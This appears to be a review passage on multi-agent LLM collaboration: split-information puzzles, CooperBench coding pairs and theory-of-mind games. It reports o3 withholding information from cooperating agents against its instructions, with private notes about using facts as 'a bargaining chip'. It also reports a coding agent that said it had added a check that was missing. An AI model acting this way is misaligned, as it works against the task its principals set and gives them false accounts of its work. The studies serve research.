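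GPT-5, the best model of 2025, was an exception, with almost no interaction gap on this test. It solved mazes of up to 12 by 12 cells perfectly when it worked alone, even from two half-maps, and two copies lost very little on mazes of 8 by 8 and 10 by 10. Its few failures on the small mazes came from the scoring software, which couldn't read positions written as "r1c2". The software also unfairly failed Claude Sonnet 4 when its two copies split up to explore separately, which the rules didn't forbid.

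The losses were especially large in distilled models such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Davidson and colleagues suspect that models lose some of their ability to collaborate when they are distilled. The evidence is thin, since distilled models are also small. Grok 3 mini, which xAI reportedly built at its size without distillation, did far better than the larger Grok 3, but it is also a reasoning model and Grok 3 isn't. GPT-5 mini, which the study lists as distilled, scored 0.86.

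### Who speaks first

When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system, giving its position and asking for the information it lacked, while GPT-4.1 mini opened by explaining the map's symbols but proposed no way to refer to cells. When o3 replied to an opening like this, it partly copied its partner's style and planned only a step or so ahead.

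*Relay inference* uses this effect. A strong model plays the first few turns with a weak one, and then a second copy of the weak model takes the strong model's place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half of the map at that point, so it couldn't have revealed the route. The longer the weak models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

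The weak models could use a shared system once they had one, which seems to be strong evidence that they were missing interactive skill. But part of o3's contribution may simply be telling its partner what it can see. In at least one published example, o3's opening message also contains its entire half of the map. A weak model that receives this message has both halves, which is close to the solo condition. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps at all.

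Davidson and colleagues also had models label conversations from 53 pairings for signs of grounding, such as agreeing on the start and goal, sharing maps and merging them. Pairings that grounded more scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Planning more than three moves ahead also went with higher scores, but only when the agents had done some grounding first. These are correlations, and stronger models may be better at both grounding and solving mazes, which the researchers adjusted for only by sorting models into three broad tiers of strength.

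### Thirty-two tasks

In *The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues extended the design beyond mazes to 32 tasks. Eleven are spatial, such as finding a route through one-way streets. Eleven concern relations, such as questions about a family tree, and ten involve constraints, such as seating plans and meeting schedules. Neither agent's half of the information is enough to find the answer. Eleven models attempted each task 50 times in each condition.

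For a model *M* and a task *T*, the collaboration tax is

tax(*M*, *T*) = *s*(full) − *s*(pair),

where *s*(full) is the model's average score with all the information and *s*(pair) is the average score of two copies with half each. It is the interaction gap under another name. A third condition, in which one model gets both halves, splits it into two parts:

tax = [*s*(full) − *s*(both halves)] + [*s*(both halves) − *s*(pair)].

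On the spatial tasks, models averaged 74.8 with full information, 69.9 with both partial views, and 42.6 when working in pairs with one view each. Of the 32.2-point drop from full information to pairs, 4.9 points come from having to combine two partial views, and the other 27.3 appear only when there is a partner.

| Tasks | Full | Both halves | Pair | Gap in points | Gap relative to solo score | Share due to the partner |
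|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 74.8 | 69.9 | 42.6 | 32 | 43% | 85% |
| Relational | 89.7 | 86.9 | 69.7 | 20 | 22% | 86% |
| Constraint | 86.7 | 84.1 | 73.8 | 13 | 15% | 80% |

By these averages, one model with both halves keeps 93% to 97% of its full score (the paper's text gives 93% to 99%). So scattering the information lowers the score only slightly, and most of the loss arises in the conversation.

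The part of the tax that Sun and colleagues attribute to coordination includes effects other than a lack of interactive skill. The model with both halves answers as it would any other problem, with no earlier messages to mislead it. A model in a pair has to work from a growing transcript that includes its own mistakes, and it may slip into a conversational style with little working.

For all eleven models, spatial tasks had the largest relative gap and constraint tasks the smallest. This makes sense because one wrong step can ruin the rest of a route, while a mistake about one relative in a family tree affects only some of the questions.

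Sun and colleagues also report that the gap shrinks without exception as models become more capable. However, they sorted the models by gap size, which guarantees that pattern. The general trend is still plausible, since the weakest models lost about half of their solo score when paired, while GPT-5's average fell 6%, from 99.4 to 93.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell 8%, from 94.5 to 86.9. On constraint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone.

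Part of Claude's gap may come from how the study measured solo performance. Sun and colleagues let the solo model review its answer once before submitting it, reasoning that a partner's messages give a pair similar chances to reconsider. The review made almost no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-4o mini, but it raised Claude's solo score by 4.6 points. Without it, Claude's gap would have been only 3 points.

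Pairs of different models scored higher than the average of what each model scored with a copy of itself. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 35.2 and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.9, but one of each scored about 73. It didn't matter which model in that pair spoke first. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano did better when the weaker model opened (75.6 against 70.6), the reverse of what happened with o3 in the mazes. The advantage of having the stronger model open may not extend far beyond mazes, though there were only three mixed pairs, all with the same weak model.

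### Four things that failing pairs leave out

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a model describe 700 failed conversations in its own words. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes, then into four stages based on the theory of grounding. A claim is *grounded* if it can be traced to something one of the agents saw. A pair *queries* if at least one agent asks for a specific fact. It *integrates* if an agent sets out the combined information before proposing the decisive step. It *re-derives* if the agent receiving a proposed answer works through it again before either agent ends the conversation.

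Published examples illustrate these stages. On a street map, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a list of walls with the rows and columns swapped, so the walls it named didn't exist on its own map. Its partner corrected the coordinates but never questioned the walls. In a logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues and drawing conclusions. Neither asked the other for anything, and they got 1 of 12 details right. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended a maze after agreeing on a single step. In another maze, one copy drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), proposed a route through that cell, declared it open and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

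A model judge then labelled every conversation for the four behaviours, and all four were more common in successes than in failures. Four human experts labelled a sample of 100 conversations. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the judge and the experts' majority view was 0.67 to 0.73 for grounding, queries and integration, and 0.51 for re-derivation. The experts agreed with each other least about grounding (0.40), probably because one invented value is easy to overlook in a long transcript.

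These labels are good enough to show a pattern, but they don't cleanly separate four causes of failure. About 67% of failed conversations lacked at least two of the behaviours. Integration was never the only one missing, and was usually missing along with re-derivation. A conversation that ends after four messages will lack most of the behaviours whatever went wrong. Another 13% of failures had all four behaviours and still produced a poor answer.

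### How much a prompt recovers

If the agents fail because these behaviours are missing, prompting for the behaviours should help. Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt. Each agent had to give a source for every claim, ask its partner a specific question in its second message, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and keep the conversation open until its partner had shown its own working. They also left out one instruction at a time to see what each contributed.

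| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the gap recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 38.3% | 24% to 52% |
| Without sources | 27.7% | 13% to 43% |
| Without the question | 18.4% | 5% to 32% |
| Without the combined information | 36.3% | 23% to 50% |
| Without re-derivation | 9.9% | −4% to 23% |

The full prompt raised scores by 7.9 points. Another table shows average scores rising only from 40.2 to 43.9 over 31 tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why the gains differ. The starting score of 40.2 is far below the average for all eleven models, about 62, so the smaller gain may come mainly from weaker models.

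Removing the re-derivation instruction mattered most. Removing the integration instruction hardly mattered, even though integration had been the best single predictor of a small gap. Without the re-derivation instruction, the share recovered fell from 27.1% to 2.3% on spatial tasks, from 41.4% to 2.8% on relational tasks and from 52.5% to 29.4% on constraint tasks. The intervals are wide, especially within each family of tasks, but re-derivation seems to help in all three families. Sun and colleagues put more stress on the differences between families, each of which has its own bottleneck, such as grounding for relational tasks.

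Sun and colleagues argue that a prompt couldn't fix a real limit on reasoning, which is reasonable but leaves two explanations open. The models may lack interactive skill, meaning the habit of asking and checking with a partner. Or they may have reasoning they don't use, meaning they can work through the partner's proposal but don't do it in a conversation. The large effect of the re-derivation instruction favours unused reasoning, since it asks an agent to solve the problem again and show its steps. Conversations under the full prompt also contained 43% more text in fewer turns. A prompt that asked only for more working, without mentioning the partner, would help to separate the explanations, but Sun and colleagues didn't test one.

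*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) reports a similar improvement on different puzzles. Pairs of GPT-4o agents described abstract shapes to each other, filled in a grid together, found differences between two pictures and guided each other across a map. They succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations, and in 70.5% of 200 more after the researchers added instructions aimed at common failures. This result supports the remedy, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and without a solo condition the study doesn't measure an interaction gap.

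### Harder to share, or harder to notice

Two agents solving a maze together could avoid most of the difficulty by copying out their maps in their first messages. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) makes this impractical by using games with photographs, chess positions and tables of people, and by limiting each player to 128 tokens in total. The researchers varied the number of turns over which players could spread those tokens. More turns should never hurt, because players can always split a long message, and they should help if players respond to what they learn.

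Extra turns mostly didn't help. In games where one player had to identify a picture from the other's description, scores fell as the turn limit rose, largely because the models stopped too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged fewer than 4 of its 16 turns in one of these games. In a game about comparing two images, its accuracy with a hidden chain of thought fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with sixteen, while its accuracy without a hidden chain of thought rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that thinking and conversation may sometimes substitute for each other. People did about as well as the models and used fewer tokens.

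The agents in these experiments know that their partner has different information, but the agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) don't. Groups have to choose between options, such as places to shelter in a flood. The facts that everyone has point to a wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are spread around the group. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, which is 51 points lower, or 63% lower in relative terms. The agents could use the decisive facts once one of them mentioned those facts, but they rarely looked for them.

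People have this problem too. On three of the tasks, individuals with all the facts chose correctly 60.4% of the time and human groups 38.5%, a drop of 22 points, or 36% in relative terms. GPT-4.1 fell from 73.3% to 23.3%, a drop of 50 points, or 68%. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the situation, but it reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy much more than people's.

### Capability and newer models

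In the study by Li, Naito and Shirado, solo accuracy did not reliably predict how well a group would do, which is evidence against the gap simply shrinking as models become more capable. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that it does. Its agents could help each other without losing anything themselves, and were instructed to do so. The researchers automated requests for information and replies separately, which let them distinguish agents that couldn't carry out the exchange from agents that didn't cooperate. Several highly capable models withheld information even though they understood the goal. A small reward for sharing made them more cooperative, while models that struggled to carry out the exchange needed an explicit procedure.

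Weak reasoning can also contribute to failures. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) attributes failures in joint decisions both to poor exchange of information and to limited reasoning and mathematical ability. The tasks in *The Collaboration Tax* were meant to be easy for one model, which would hide weak reasoning, but GPT-4o mini averaged only 57.5 on them when working alone.

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, from late November 2026, Chu and Shen separate the possible causes more carefully by checking whether a message contained enough information, whether the sender chose the right facts, and whether the recipient used them correctly. In one task, an agent knows an error code and its partner has a manual that lists a yes-or-no decision for every code. With 64 tokens for messages, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 questions correctly when the first agent asked about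 its code, but only 74 when the partner had to send what it could from the manual without knowing the code. The smaller Gemma 4 E4B clearly lacked interactive skill here. It often failed to benefit from asking because it left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges.

In another version, the recipient received the whole manual in a compact form, but Qwen3.5 27B answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. The difference is only three questions, but it shows how a failure that looks like poor communication can come from too low a reasoning limit.

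*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, from October 2026, is the closest thing to a rerun of the mazes on newer models. Two copies of GPT-5.4 nano had a success rate close to zero, but this is not a direct replication, because the mazes had only one correct route, the agents had a small, fixed number of rounds, and they could use at most 2,048 tokens to reason. The researchers got better results by having agents send probabilities for the next step and correcting these with a small program trained on earlier mazes. After four rounds, the correction at least doubled the success rate compared with uncorrected probabilities for all four models tested.

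For GPT-5.4 nano, however, a much cruder rule worked about as well as the trained correction. The correct step was down or right 97% of the time, so whenever the model preferred up or left, the rule gave down and right equal probability instead. Most of that model's improvement therefore came from knowing how the mazes were laid out. GPT-5 gained slightly more from the trained correction than from the crude rule, so its probabilities probably carried some useful information.

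None of these studies includes the leading models of November 2026. The tasks are also artificial, which could bias the results in either direction. Dividing a problem at random makes the agents exchange far more information than colleagues who could choose how to share the work. But every puzzle has one checkable answer and the agents share a goal, and real collaborators can't always count on these conditions.

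## Models working on a shared task

Many developers now run several coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. When two agents change the same software, their changes have to work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models from 2025 could make such compatible changes.

### Two features in one program

CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers made sure one program can contain both. But the features affect the same code, and in 77.3% of tasks even the researchers' separate solutions conflict.

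One task uses Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates, which has a function that sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. One agent adds an option that sets whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other adds an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of the function.

Each agent works on its own copy of the code and can't see its partner's. It can send a message at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. Each agent can take up to 100 actions. Software then merges the two sets of edits. If they conflict, a small model tries to resolve trivial conflicts, such as differences in layout. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent adds both features.

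These are the results, calculated from the published numbers of successes:

| Model | Solo score | Interactive score | Gap in points | Gap relative to solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8 | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 2 | 27% |

The paper reports an overall loss of 30% in its abstract and 41% in an appendix, and a loss of about 50% for the leading models in its introduction. The 41% figure gives equal weight to each difficulty level. Adding up the successes of all five models gives a relative loss of 46%, so the 30% figure looks too low.

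Success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, on 46 tasks that were evidently easier than most. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If the features succeed or fail independently, the two-agent result implies that each has a √0.686, or about 83%, chance of working, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that the agents interfered with each other, although 46 tasks are too few to estimate by how much.

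### Agreeing on lines but not on behaviour

Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits. When their work was merged in the ordinary way and conflicts were not repaired, GPT-5's success rate was 13.9% without messages and 20.4% with them. But once the software had resolved the conflicts it could, the rate was 27.9% either way. Averaged over the five models, it was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, even though agents used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate.

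Pairs of coding agents that announced a plan in their first message had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also asked fewer questions for each plan they stated. Khatua and colleagues think that such questions often mean that trouble has already started. *The Collaboration Tax* found instead that asking a partner for specific facts was associated with success, but in its puzzles the partner held facts that the agent needed.

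The two agents working on Jinja exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words in all, mostly about which lines each would edit. One mentioned that the option for upper and lower case should be off by default, to match another function. The other added both options to its own copy and reported that the case option was on, and neither agent noticed the mismatch.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing on where to edit but neglect what the code should do. The study's prompt may have encouraged this, because it instructed agents to prevent merge conflicts, give exact line numbers and divide files into separate sections, but contained almost nothing about agreeing on how the features should behave.

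The researchers also read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent knew its partner's plan but ignored it. In one run, an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner explained where its code would go. The first agent then worked as if that code wouldn't exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had no way to look.
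- **Communication (26%).** The exchange itself broke down, as when an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer.

The agent already had its partner's plan in its context, so missing information can't explain the failures of expectation. A lack of interactive skill explains them better, though an agent late in a long programming session might also lose track of a much earlier message.

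### Newer models and ways to coordinate

The gap remains large in a newer model. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of programming requests from different people. In 50 "contradictory" pairs, both agents have to change the same code and the obvious solutions are incompatible, although a solution that satisfies both requests exists. In 35 "complementary" pairs, the agents write separate pieces that have to fit together. They fail if, for example, one piece produces a list and the other expects a dictionary.

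| Condition | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with messages (best of four versions) | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

For agents unaware of each other, the gap is 46 points (74% of the solo score) on contradictory pairs and 29 points (34%) on complementary ones. Three open-weight models, each run in two coding programs, showed the same pattern.

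Part of this gap arises because an agent can't allow for a request it doesn't know about. But agents with a message channel could have shared their requests, and they still did much worse than a single agent on contradictory pairs. Timing was one problem, since agents read fewer than a quarter of messages before making their first edit and never read about a third. CooperBench avoids this by putting messages directly into the prompt, but messages didn't raise success there either.

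Giving both agents both requests brought them close to the solo score. They seem able to coordinate once each knows what the other needs, but in 15% of these conversations one agent withdrew and the other did all the work, effectively solo.

Working in turn also recovered most of the loss, because the second agent could build on the first agent's code. Showing the second agent the history of earlier edits raised the share of handovers in which it overwrote them from 15% to 30%. Agents often seem to have treated edits they knew were someone else's as failed attempts at their own task.

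In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) tried to keep the benefits of taking turns while still allowing some parallel work. On 30 CooperBench pairs, a planning model first declared which parts of the code each agent would change, and software made the agents take turns if those parts overlapped. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, the same as when agents always took turns. The software found an overlap in 96.7% of runs, so the agents rarely worked in parallel. A more selective version allowed more parallel work but stopped the run whenever an agent made an undeclared edit, and its success rate was only 22.2%.

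### A rule that nobody owned

Two agents can also discuss the right question without settling it. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote small Python programs. They turned each run into a network whose nodes are agents and files. The links are messages, file writes and file reads, and each link has a time and a cost.

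In one task, a team writes an eight-step program for calculating invoices. The step that works out tax must pass on an unrounded amount, and the last step must round every figure once. Teams of two and four agents each succeeded in nine of ten runs, and in those teams one agent wrote both steps. In teams of eight, each agent wrote one step, so the agents writing these two steps each had only their own half of the rounding rule. All ten runs failed on rounding, although the agents discussed it in every run and sent more messages than the four-agent teams. This looks like a failure of grounding, because the agents never established that they understood rounding in the same way.

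Teams can succeed even when the work is split this finely. On a longer program with sixteen steps, teams of sixteen agents succeeded in all 20 runs when they were free to use shared files. The problems with the invoices probably came more from one rule that spanned two agents' parts of the work than from the size of the team.

Bigger teams sent many more messages. On a task where agents held different parts of one specification, the average rose from 6.1 messages with two agents to 71.3 with eight. Much of the increase came from agents contacting each other for the first time, and the average number of messages from one agent to another fell from about three to 1.27. The task had only four parts, which left four of the eight agents without one and with little to do. Those four sent 62% of the messages.

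Putting one agent in charge did not reliably help. When two members of a four-agent team held contradictory rules, teams with a coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and teams without one in 12 of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers told only the coordinator about its role, so the other agents had no particular reason to follow it.

### When helping costs nothing

Most of these failures could come from agents that try to cooperate but do it badly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tries to distinguish inability from unwillingness in eight models from 2025 by automating either the agents' requests for information or their replies. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them and complete as many tasks as they can in 20 rounds. Each task needs four pieces, and a public directory lists who has them. An agent keeps its own copy of anything it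 sends, so it loses nothing by sharing.

If software sends all requests, a low score should mean that agents aren't sharing. If software answers all requests, a low score should mean that agents can't work out what to ask for or when to submit a task. In separate runs, the researchers added either a short protocol (request what you need, send what others ask for, submit when ready) or a reward for sharing, worth 10% of a task. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a proportion of the number a simple perfect strategy completes.

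| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | With protocol | With reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
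| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

By this test, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini can do the work but don't share. Gemini 2.5 Flash shares but does the work poorly, and GPT-4.1 mini is poor at both.

The diagnosis is convincing for o3. In 39.3% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one figure "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. The reward also helped o3 more than the protocol did, as expected if o3 was withholding information.

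This explanation is much less convincing for o3-mini, which almost never wrote such notes and answered 94.6% of requests under normal conditions. When software took over the requests, its score fell from 50% to 17%, and it submitted only 61% of the tasks it was ready to complete, down from 95%. Unwillingness to share shouldn't make an agent do worse when it no longer has to ask. The many automatic requests may have distracted it, which would be a form of context burden.

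The diagnosis also doesn't reliably predict which remedy works better. GPT-5 mini supposedly failed to cooperate, but it gained more from the protocol than from the reward. The protocol includes an instruction to send information when asked, so it could have changed the model's willingness to cooperate as well as its competence.

Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a substantial relationship. The experiment also didn't test the models alone, so it can't show whether the interaction gap grows or shrinks with capability.

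### How fair is the comparison?

CooperBench's solo agent has advantages beyond not needing a partner. It works on a single copy of the code, so it can see how the two features fit together and test them as it goes. A pair never gets to see the merged program or fix it, though human programmers would normally do both. The limit on actions is less of a concern, because two agents have up to 200 actions between them and Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit.

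Nikolaev's results suggest that working on separate copies does little harm unless the agents' changes conflict. On pairs that CooperBench labels as free of conflict, agents succeeded in 40.0% of runs whether they worked at the same time or in turn. On pairs labelled as conflicting, they succeeded in 6.7% of runs when working at the same time and 60.0% when working in turn. There were only 15 pairs of each kind.

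*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) examined how often real code changes that work separately fail when merged. Agents independently rewrote 417 pairs of changes that programmers had made to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Just one of 834 runs had a test failure that appeared only after merging. When the researchers instead constructed tasks in which one change altered code that the other relied on, GPT-5.5's work failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs. An accurate message about the finished change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs.

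The low figure for real changes is probably too low, because the researchers kept only pairs whose human versions merged cleanly, and reviewers may already have removed any clashes. CooperBench deliberately chooses features that are likely to clash, so its gap measures how well agents handle clashes. The gap should be much smaller when developers give their agents unrelated jobs.

Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which they say usually benefit from extra members, but they give no human scores on these tasks. People who could only exchange text and never saw the merged program might do badly too. In Li, Naito and Shirado's experiment, human groups did worse than well-informed individuals, though their drop was less than half of GPT-4.1's. Human programmers' changes also conflicted about 36% of the time when software tried to merge them, in one batch of candidate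 pairs that Xia and colleagues examined. This figure doesn't measure how often human teams fail, because the programmers may have worked months apart and had already made their changes fit the code as it stood at the time.

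## Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Many pairs of agents in CooperBench failed because one agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if it didn't. People rarely disregard what they know so completely, and tests of theory of mind usually assume that anyone who can predict a partner will also act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this assumption is a mistake with language models, because good literal theory of mind (predicting a partner) does not guarantee good functional theory of mind (acting well on the prediction).

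### A partner who always plays rock

Suppose a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always plays rock. A sensible player would notice within a few rounds and switch to paper. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), illustrates the failure to act on a prediction with a model that predicts rock but plays scissors. In the first experiments by Riemer and colleagues, most models instead tended to spread their moves about evenly over all three options. That is the safe choice against an unknown opponent, but against this one it wins far less often than playing paper.

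The researchers measured literal theory of mind by the distance between the partner's real moves and the moves the model predicts. In these games that is simply the share of wrong predictions. For functional theory of mind they used regret,

Δ = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ),

where *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t*, *r*\*ₜ is the reward of the best possible strategy against this partner, and the sum runs over all rounds. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Paper beats rock every time, so the best strategy earns 1 per round. Spreading moves evenly earns 0 on average, a regret of 1 per round, and always playing scissors would bring a regret of 2.

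They also calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions. If this is much lower than its actual regret, the model is failing to use what it can predict.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
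| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played almost at random. The predictions are less impressive than they look, because after fifty rocks in a row a language model can get "rock" right by continuing the pattern. When Riemer and colleagues instead asked Mixtral what the next move would be, its accuracy fell to 59.6%, and with a chain of thought it fell to 33.5%, about the level of chance.

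The bad play may be a failure of reasoning rather than a social one. In another test, the researchers told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do, so it had nothing left to predict. Its regret was still 0.24, three times that of the simple learning program. Telling it to maximise its reward brought this down to 0.15. But when they also removed the record of earlier rounds, regret rose to 1.28, worse than random play. Llama apparently relied on which moves had won before and could not reliably work out a winning reply from the rules, a weakness that would matter without a partner too.

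In this game, a chain of thought reduced Llama 3's regret from 0.44 to 0.21, and three worked examples reduced it to 0.12. The last model in the table, a small reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, played slightly better than the learning program even though it predicted its partner badly, so either ability can occur without the other. It did well only because the partner never changed. Against a partner who copied its previous move, its regret was 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the learning program.

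### Taking turns

An older example comes from a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7; otherwise, both get nothing. People who play repeatedly often settle on taking turns.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two events, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so the two players chose the same event in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, this earns GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35, whereas taking turns would earn each of them 85. GPT-4 could predict the alternation when asked, and it coordinated better when the researchers had it predict its partner's next move before choosing its own. Doing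 this also improved coordination with human partners and made them more likely to think they were playing with a person.

GPT-4 improved once it had to write the prediction down, which fits the explanation that models have reasoning they don't use. The same approach did not work as well for the open models. Mixtral received its own predictions for rock, paper, scissors, which were 92.0% correct, but still had a regret of 0.64.

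Failing to adapt is not always a mistake, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or betray the other, and betrayal always scores more points in a single round. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had betrayed it once. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would betray it once and otherwise cooperate, it betrayed the partner in all ten rounds. This strategy scores the most points against such a partner, so GPT-4 may have been using its prediction well.

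These results are for models from 2023. The distilled reasoning model did much better at the football-and-ballet game, with a regret of 0.05 points per round against a partner who copied its last move. Against the same kind of partner in the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves but still had a regret of 4.79 points per round. So even a model that reasons before acting can adapt well in one game and badly in another.

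### What people know and what they will do

*SimpleToM* looks for a similar break using short stories. A can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is she aware of the mould? Will she pay or report it? If she pays, was that reasonable? Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had language models write 3,600 such stories, and kept only the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The benchmark now covers 21 models, including these five:

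| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5's score falls by 34 percentage points (35% in relative terms) from awareness to behaviour, and by 58.5 points (59%) from awareness to judgement. These drops show that a model can correctly answer that Mary is unaware of the mould and still predict that she will act as if she knew about it. They don't measure an interaction gap, because the model answers every question alone. They also don't measure functional theory of mind in the strict sense, because predicting what Mary will do doesn't require the model to adapt to her.

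Gu and colleagues tried several remedies on three models. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. The table compares two others: asking the model to think step by step, and reminding it of its own answer to the awareness question.

| Model and question | No help | Step by step | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 57.2% | 89.5% |
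| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 77.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3% | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | 10.0% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9% | 39.4% | 84.1% |

The reminder removes most of the drop in behaviour scores. Thinking step by step helps much less, possibly because the reasoning can leave out the fact that matters. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without considering that the neighbour couldn't see the snake. Setting o1 to high reasoning effort raised its behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%.

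Van Duijn and colleagues report that other researchers found accuracy on theory of mind tests can fall as chains of thought get longer. They also describe a more promising method, thought-tracing, in which a model lists several guesses about what a person thinks and reweighs them as the person acts. This method outperforms leading reasoning models on several tests and produces shorter outputs.

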